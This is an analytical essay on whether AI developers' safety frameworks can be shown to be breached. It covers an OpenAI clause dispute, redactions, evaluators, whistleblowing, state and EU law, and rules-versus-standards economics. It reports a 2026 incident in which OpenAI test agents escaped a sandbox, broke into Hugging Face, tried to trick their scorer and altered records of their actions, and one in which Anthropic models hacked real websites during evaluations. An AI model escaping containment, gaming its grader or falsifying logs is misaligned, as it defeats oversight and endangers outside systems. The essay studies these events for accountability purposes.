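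The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out one of those safeguards, protection against misalignment, which should stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The dispute is over one row of a table in which OpenAI lists each capability threshold, its associated risk and the safeguards required. For models that are High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and states no further condition. But the risk column describes models that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise its ability to track every other risk. That sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human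 direction.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as requiring the protection for any model that is High in cybersecurity once OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI bases its reading on the risk column and says such a model needs the protection only if it also has long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics acknowledge. The column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the cybersecurity row is the only High row in the table that requires protection against misalignment. It is also the only High row that mentions the risk of models escaping OpenAI's controls. The misalignment safeguard therefore seems meant for that risk, which OpenAI says arises only when a model can act alone for a long time.

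An appendix to the framework supports the critics' reading. It lists claims OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, including that the model lacks autonomous capability, as shown by tests of long-range autonomy. If OpenAI can satisfy the requirement by proving that the model lacks autonomy, it is odd to say that the same lack means the requirement never applied. On this view, OpenAI could have complied by running good tests and writing up the results. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it did not have robust tests of long-range autonomy and had to "lean on proxy evaluations".

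The readings therefore differ in practice over what OpenAI must do when it is unsure. The Midas Project's reading requires safeguards until OpenAI has shown that the model lacks autonomy, while OpenAI's requires none until there is evidence that the model has it. In the same system card, OpenAI treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason for safeguards but doubt about its autonomy as a reason to go without them, and it did not explain the difference.

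The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model find new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its own cybersecurity tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

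OpenAI had monitored its employees' use of the model only after the event, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach, whereas on OpenAI's reading the monitoring was an extra precaution that it had no duty to take.

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, explained what it had meant, and promised to clarify it in future versions. This followed Popper's rule against changing a definition silently. However, OpenAI announced its interpretation on the day the clause first mattered, when a company has the strongest reason to prefer the convenient reading. An internal document from 2025 showing the same interpretation would greatly reduce the suspicion that OpenAI chose it for convenience.

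Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project also said that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, a criticism that holds whichever reading is correct. Ten months later, OpenAI does not appear to have published the clarified text.

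### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Both had reduced refusals and ran without the usual production safeguards. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI (2026) described as "highly isolated" and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and used accounts on four other services.

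OpenAI at first thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. But METR and another research group, Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI's request and found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers, and some altered the records of what they had done. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

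OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week. Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and disclosed the incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

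The public learned of this failure because the agents attacked a company that had its own security team and chose to disclose the attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders might not have found out.

### Did the framework cover the work?

OpenAI applies its framework to new deployments, including agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. It can also apply the framework to a model still in development if it foresees a severe risk. A prototype more capable than Sol seems a good candidate for coverage, but a reader could argue that running a test is not deploying a model.

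The framework more clearly covered Sol, which OpenAI had classified as High. For High models, the framework requires security controls during development, including isolated workloads, regular checks that the controls work, and staff on call at all hours to respond to incidents "rapidly". A week of ignorance is hard to reconcile with these requirements. OpenAI could reply that it had all these controls but they failed, which would not break a promise to have them. In a letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) made the more pointed accusation that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated. If OpenAI never checked, that would be much better evidence of a breach than the escape itself.

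The agents had worked for days without human direction, so they seemed to have long-range autonomy, which means the misalignment safeguard would apply even on OpenAI's own reading. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, made this point to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI can still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", even though this one involved more than a thousand agents.

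The sentence disputed in February described the danger of models getting past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and five months later some did. But reading it more strictly might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and acknowledged in August that this had left out some runs in which models used tools. The break-in happened during an evaluation, which a rule about internal deployment might not have covered either.

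Several experts told Nolan that the prototype seemed to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this but admitted that the text left room for dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels", and nobody had shown that the flaws used in the attack were varied enough. The other requires a model to carry out a novel attack on a "hardened" target when given only a general goal, and OpenAI has not said whether Hugging Face was hardened.

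OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September, it called Astra the first model to receive that designation, so the prototype had not received it. If the prototype did have Critical abilities, OpenAI either reached a false finding or never made a determination. Either failure would have made little practical difference for the prototype itself, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

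### What "extends beyond" concedes

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It did not admit to a breach, and it was writing partly about more capable future models. But a company that says it needs to go beyond its framework is conceding that it could follow the framework and still leave an important danger uncovered, which is how a policy failure comes about.

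Whether the break-in was a policy failure depends on how dangerous it was. The damage at Hugging Face was far below OpenAI's standard for severe harm. The risk is harder to judge. The agents had a narrow goal and no evident reason to attack a hospital or a bank. But they chose their own target, and OpenAI did not know what they were doing. A similar group of agents with a different goal might have chosen a target where an attack would have hurt people.

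The incident was not isolated, which weakens OpenAI's other possible defense, that even a good framework can only make accidents rarer and it had bad luck. OpenAI found a few more outside accounts that its models had accessed during other evaluations. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Anthropic then discovered that its own models had breached real systems during testing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a break-in, which it traced to a configuration error by an outside testing company.

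Three companies made these reports within a few weeks, so they are more than the single odd report that Popper thought could not refute a theory. They are good evidence that the industry's usual precautions for testing hacking ability were inadequate. OpenAI's case is most likely a policy failure, but it may also be a breach, depending on what the company did to check its test environment.

### Why missed dates are easier to prove

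| Case | What the company had undertaken | Kind of failure | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late evaluations | Tests every three months | Breach | Admitted |
| xAI's late framework | A framework by February 2025 | Breach | Clear from the dates |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | No release of a model that lies in more than half of the MASK scenarios | Breach, unless coding models were exempt | The score is clear, but xAI denies that the rule applied |
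| Google's Deep Think | New evaluations after a material improvement | Possible breach | Depends on Google's records |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Protection against misalignment | Possible breach | Depends on the wording |
| Hugging Face break-in | Security and safeguards for dangerous models | Probable policy failure, possible breach | The event is certain, but its classification is not |

Williams and Freund distinguish the procedural commitments in Anthropic's first policy, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, from its commitments about dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. Both breaches in the table that are beyond serious dispute are procedural. No company has admitted, in any of the six cases, that it released a model with insufficient safeguards or wrongly placed one below a threshold.

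But the distinction does not explain every case. Anyone could see that xAI's model had exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, which was a safety rule, while nobody outside Google could tell whether it had met its procedural duty to run new evaluations. A breach is easiest to prove when the company has committed to a date or a number and the facts needed to check it are public. Such commitments are more common in procedural clauses, which is probably why those clauses account for most proven breaches.

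Six cases are also a small sample, and they come mostly from companies' own disclosures and from one watchdog group. We also can't conclude from them that companies rarely misjudge risk, because wrong judgments may come to light less often than missed deadlines. Suppose companies miss ten deadlines and make ten wrong judgments about safety. If 90 percent of the missed deadlines come to light but only 10 percent of the wrong judgments do, the public will see nine missed deadlines and one wrong judgment.

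Wrong judgments may also be more likely when much depends on them. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not believe that this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but outsiders can do little to check.

Companies have sometimes responded to these cases by loosening the clause involved. Anthropic doubled the interval between its tests after the late round, although it also decided to track compliance better. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it promised to write the narrower meaning of its clause into the framework. Both changes may be sensible, but if companies keep relaxing the rules they are caught breaking, the number of proven breaches will fall even if the models are no safer.

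## Who can establish a failure: outside reviewers, staff and the law

Very few people can check whether a company tested a model properly or had a safeguard running on a particular day. Outsiders cannot show that a company broke a clause, however precise, if the evidence stays inside the company.

### What the public gets to see

Companies usually publish system cards for their major models. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover some models the company uses only internally. People outside Anthropic learned about Model 2 from one of these reports. The public does not get the full test data, the internal arguments about what the results mean, or the passages Anthropic removes.

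Anthropic allows itself to redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public, or protect someone's privacy. It must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. These notices may reveal little. The table of contents of Anthropic's February report lists one item as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what that appendix is about.

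Redactions can also change the impression a report gives. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

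METR faced a similar problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it a great deal of internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

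Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about these redactions. Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted text. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

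Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research, because rivals could use it to speed up theirs, which is the danger its automated-research threshold is meant to warn of. That justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but a legislature or regulator could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

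### When Anthropic must bring in reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", enough that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

Any of four parties can decide that a report is significantly redacted: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is fairly good, since the trust could do so against the executives' wishes. But the trust can't decide that a model is highly capable. If Anthropic placed a model just below the automated-research threshold and redacted all the important evidence about it, no review would be compulsory. The August report came close to this, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold, and METR reviewed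 the section on automated research by agreement.

Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, whatever it covers. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

When the full process applies, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with people there, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic must give them the report within a week of giving it to the board, and may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential information, but they can criticize the report and Anthropic's conduct. They must also address whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the company, so readers would know when a missing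 passage was important even if they never saw it.

The yearly compliance review is much narrower, because it covers only procedure. Anthropic could publish every Risk Report on time, underestimate the danger in each one, and still pass. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result, so a reviewer could find a breach that the public never hears about.

### METR's review of the February report

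Outside criticism has had some effect. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not easily replace its entry-level researchers and so was far from automating research in any important field.

METR examined this argument from 6 March. A small team received a private supplement describing the evidence, including Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster progress, and could question the company's staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

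The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49 percent.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it received only summaries of these conversations. But checking only the alarming answers can bias a survey even without pressure. If one in ten people misread the question, about one of the 11 reassuring answers would also be a mistake, and nobody would have corrected it.

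The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and its main table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests suggested the same and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's claim was therefore probably true, and its weak argument was not clearly a breach, but the same argument might have failed to reveal a danger if there had been one.

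METR also found a factual error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In May, METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, which were to correct the count and to add the missing word "modest" to the description of the improvements. The updated version dropped those two objections and kept the larger ones about the survey and the argument.

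The review therefore had a small effect on the record. METR could refute the statement about the participants only because Anthropic had let it see more than the public could. The review may also have influenced the policy itself. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold on 2 April, eight days after METR sent it a draft list of disagreements. Anthropic attributed the change to "further discussion" without mentioning METR, so the timing doesn't prove that the review prompted it.

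The process was slow, however. By the time METR published, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR's terms with Anthropic improved over the year. During the review of the February report, Anthropic could veto publication, although it did not do so and redacted nothing. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its work on Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had been able to review and edit. METR had 10 business days with the model and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. By November, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

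In autumn 2026, Anthropic began bringing in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can observe models during training, follow release decisions, talk to employees, and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. The team has six METR employees, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

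Evaluators like these could settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. Someone working inside Google in February could have seen whether it tested the new version of Deep Think before releasing it. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have asked in early August for the document that specified a Critical standard.

But Anthropic's policy doesn't mention embedded evaluators, so the company could remove them without breaching it. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it some interest in finding the models safe. METR, by contrast, is a nonprofit and did its September evaluation unpaid.

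Access also can't make a vague threshold precise, so evaluators with every file may still disagree about what the company promised. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but Mowshowitz reports that the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that a crossing by mid-July is plausible, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low at that time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

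Other developers have also given METR access, at least for a pilot study. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the study, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and assessed whether AI agents inside these companies might escape control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cases it identified in the report.

### What staff can report

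Employees see more than any outside reviewer. Anthropic must share the full text of each Risk Report with at least 200 of them, who could object if the public version left out something important. If 200 employees each had an independent 1 percent chance of speaking up about a misleading report, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 percent. The real chance could be much lower, because they have the same employer and many of the same reasons to trust it, so their choices are not independent.

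Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and they can take complaints about the officer to a board member. The company promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

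These protections are useful, but reports usually go no further than the board. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public, so it could never tell the public and still follow the policy. Changing "may" to "will, within 30 days" would help outsiders a lot, and the company could still leave out sensitive details.

Staff also can't report what nobody has noticed. Mowshowitz points out that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that on three occasions they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

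### What the laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a breach of the framework can also be a breach of the law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a code of practice to show how they meet those duties.

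| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Similar duties, modelled on California's | Signatories give it to the regulator, follow it, and publish a summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
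| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027, under the terms agreed at signing | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Companies may redact what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check what the public did not see.

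Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, it could publish its reasons and complain to the state, but it could not sue OpenAI under SB 53 and demand the records. So far, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a company for departing from its framework.

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company. A developer has to describe its thresholds, but the law does not set them. The company can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could follow a weaker rule for almost a month before the public heard about the change. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on timing, because the company must publish any new version by the day it takes effect.

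### Two documents for one company

Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal duties from their best-known safety policies. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and says its older *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

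A company can have a good reason to keep its legal and voluntary documents separate. The laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important. But if a company designates only the legal document as its framework under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary one may not violate the state-enforced duty to follow the framework.

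OpenAI's two documents differ in several ways that matter here.

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Manipulating people | Dropped in 2025 | Included, but with no levels of risk defined |
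| Models at the most dangerous level | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No order to halt, but no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its requirements | No such exception |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm but requires less at the most dangerous level. It also omits the sentence about long-range autonomy that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute centered on. If a similar dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the disputed safeguard is not part of its framework under California law. Critics could answer that OpenAI says the two documents "together" set out its practices, and that the legal one refers readers to the voluntary one for details of how the company decides on releases. A court would have to decide how much of the voluntary document counts as part of the legal framework.

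The law partly covers the voluntary policies, because the ban on misleading statements applies to what a company publishes about catastrophic risk, whatever the document is called. If a developer falsely wrote in a voluntary report that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities, the state could act on that statement. Acting on a broken plan would be much harder, since the company may have sincerely meant to follow it at the time.

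### Does liability make companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to write promises they cannot break. Suppose a company is considering a rule to stop training within 24 hours of a serious security alert. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that it will break the rule, which would cost it $20 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. The rule would cost an expected $2 million a year, while "we will respond appropriately" would cost almost nothing. If either wording is legal, the company's lawyers will prefer the vague one.

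The small penalty in SB 53 does little to correct this. If a week's delay would cost a company $50 million, a $1 million fine won't make it keep a promise to wait. But the fine may affect what the company promises, since it can leave a clause out without penalty.

OpenAI's legal document gives some support to this worry. It was written to meet "baseline legal requirements" and omits the order to halt, which is the firmest instruction in the company's voluntary framework. The EU code calls for measurable tiers of risk to prevent vagueness. OpenAI calls its cybersecurity tiers "measurable thresholds", but they depend on phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and "reasonably hardened targets", without giving numbers. Still, we can't tell from one document what OpenAI would have written without the law, and the company may have left out the order to halt because the law did not require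 it.

Liability has a better effect on factual claims. Under US securities law, investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions in a prospectus, so a company takes a risk if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In about two weeks, Anthropic's prospectus went from a general warning to a declaration that the company had met its automated-research threshold. METR published its two reports during the same period. We can't separate the influence of lawyers, METR and new evidence, but Anthropic made its clearest statement about the threshold in a document where a misleading one could get it sued.

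A law can avoid rewarding empty promises by setting some of the content of companies' frameworks. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Under such a law, a company could not escape a duty by leaving it out of its own framework. But the legislature would have to write the duty precisely, and it would have the same trouble with words like "sufficient" as the companies do.

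### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This allegation does not depend on OpenAI having broken its own safety framework, because a company can follow its own rules and still take too little care.

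The frameworks could still be useful evidence, because even a clause too vague to be broken can show what the company knew. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an escape when it had described the danger in its *Preparedness Framework* more than a year earlier.

If the state argued that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, it would probably start with the legal document, which OpenAI had published less than two months before the break-in became public. OpenAI wrote in it that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that it runs its models in closed environments and normally limits their connections to the outside. OpenAI could reply that the agents defeated these restrictions, or that the document's risk assessment process covers only some cases of internal use. As with the voluntary framework, the outcome might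 depend on whether OpenAI had checked that the test environment was closed.

Outsiders have had no way to find that out. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. The case could therefore produce better evidence about OpenAI's precautions than any system card, even if the judgment does not rely on the framework. If the two sides settle early, much of that evidence may never become public.

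## When flexibility is justified, and how to keep it open to refutation

Courts often apply vague wording. No legislature has listed every precaution an AI company must take before it tests a hacking agent, so if California's suit against OpenAI goes to trial, a court will probably have to judge afterward whether the company took enough care. Legal scholars and economists have studied when vague wording works better than a precise rule. Their arguments support much of the discretion in safety frameworks, but some of this research also explains how a company can keep that discretion and still make promises it could be caught breaking.

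### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterward. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. A rule is harder to write because lawmakers must determine the right answer in advance, but it is easier to apply. Kaplow therefore favors rules for situations that come up often and standards for rare or varied ones.

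Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 each time it is applied, while a standard takes 10 to write and 10 each time it is applied. After five cases, the rule has taken 105 units and the standard 60. After 20 cases, the rule has taken 120 and the standard 210.

A flexible standard was a reasonable choice for OpenAI's Critical level in April 2025, when the company had no Critical model and could not know what the first one would be like. The argument for flexibility gets weaker with each further model, because OpenAI can write down what it decided about one and apply it to the next.

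OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement combines a standard with something close to a rule, and a model can reach the threshold by meeting either one. The standard is that the model amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other criterion is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. People could largely verify this by checking dates, but by the time they did, the danger would have been present for months. The standard can apply earlier, although people may disagree about whether it does.

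### Where precise clauses go wrong

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every possible situation. Nearly all long contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation. Similarly, OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework mainly around deploying models, and then its agents broke out during a test.

A company can satisfy a fixed measure without reducing the danger. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that OpenAI's first framework required safeguards to bring the risk from a more capable model back down to "Medium". OpenAI checked this by running its capability tests again with the safeguards on. The score was easy to check, but a model could get a low one by refusing to answer the test questions, even if a simple jailbreak could restore the dangerous ability. OpenAI dropped this approach in 2025 and called it "flawed".

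Good measures can also become unreliable. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. If the framework had named ExploitBench as its only measure, OpenAI would have had to rely on a test it no longer trusted. A clause could avoid this by specifying how to build the test instead of naming one, for example by requiring at least 20 serious flaws disclosed in the previous three months.

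The methods are still young. According to the grading rubric, scientific evidence for a framework's approach will often not exist yet, and regular revision is a sign of a robust framework. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it would be hard to make safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk, as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Lakatos's case for sheltering young research programs is somewhat persuasive here.

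Applying OpenAI's requirement to "halt further development" of a Critical model literally in August would have been a mistake, because it would have stopped safety work on Astra. OpenAI was using the smaller training runs that continued that month to study its models' behavior, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It also gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its new secure environments. Under a literal halt, none of this work on Astra could have resumed until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and the company would have had to write that standard without the experiments that could show which safeguards worked. The halt would also have covered refusal training, which is part of developing a model, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's better refusals.

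This is a good argument against that wording but a weaker one against precision. OpenAI could have promised to stop all training except runs that test or strengthen safeguards and use less than a stated amount of computing power. The useful experiments could have continued, and anyone with the company's records could have checked whether it complied.

Much of the case for discretion also supports only the freedom to be more careful than a framework requires. OpenAI, for example, didn't need a flexible clause to pause work in its research clusters after the break-in at Hugging Face. A framework can let leaders add precautions freely and restrict only their ability to drop them.

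### Why a free hand weakens a promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why people may distrust a promise that its maker is free to revisit, even if the maker is honest. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defenses. But once the houses exist, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this and build the houses, and the government then builds dams, ending up with the result it wanted to avoid even though it chose the best action available at each moment.

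Economists call this time inconsistency. The scientific background to the 2004 Nobel Prize that the two economists shared describes it as a problem in many policy decisions, including those on tax rates and monetary policy.

An AI company that promises to pause has a similar problem. Suppose the company would gain benefits worth 6 from customers, staff and governments if they trusted it to pause, and would later lose 4 by pausing. Keeping the promise would leave it 2 better off. But by the time it has to pause, it already has the 6, so it will prefer to revise the promise if it can do so freely. Outsiders who foresee this will not trust the company, and it will gain nothing. It would have done better by making the promise hard to revise.

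Defenders of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy argue that openly withdrawing a promise is better than formally keeping one the company would not honor. That may be right once keeping the promise is about to hurt the company, but Kydland and Prescott's argument applies earlier, when the company could still have made the promise binding.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested a two-year delay before new economic policy rules took effect. That is far too long for AI, where a company may release several generations of models in that time, but a shorter delay could serve the same purpose. The exception for emergencies is harder to design, because a company under pressure has a reason to call almost anything an emergency.

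### Exits with a price

Governments face the same difficulty when they agree to lower their trade barriers. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied escape clauses, which let a country suspend a concession without violating the agreement. In their model, two governments first agree on the penalty for using the escape clause. They then set their trade barriers over many periods, and in each period an unpredictable shock changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. A government under severe pressure can keep its barriers low, raise them temporarily and pay the penalty, or cheat, which ends the cooperation.

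If the penalty for using an escape clause is too low, governments use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too high, they will not use the clause, and a severe enough shock ends the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a moderate penalty makes an agreement more durable.

The same reasoning applies to a safety rule. Suppose temporarily setting the rule aside is worth 8 to the company in a real emergency and 3 under ordinary competitive pressure.

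| Price of leaving | Net gain in an emergency | Net gain under ordinary pressure | When the company leaves the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Both times |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | Only in the emergency |
| 10 | −2 | −7 | Never |

If the company can scrap the rule permanently, a penalty meant to prevent any temporary departure may lead it to do so. Suppose escaping the rule in an emergency is worth 8 to the company, and scrapping it would lose the company 7 in trust. With a penalty of 10, the company would lose 2 by leaving the rule temporarily but gain 1 by scrapping it, so it would choose to scrap the rule. With a penalty of 5, it would gain 3 by leaving temporarily, so it would do that and the rule would survive.

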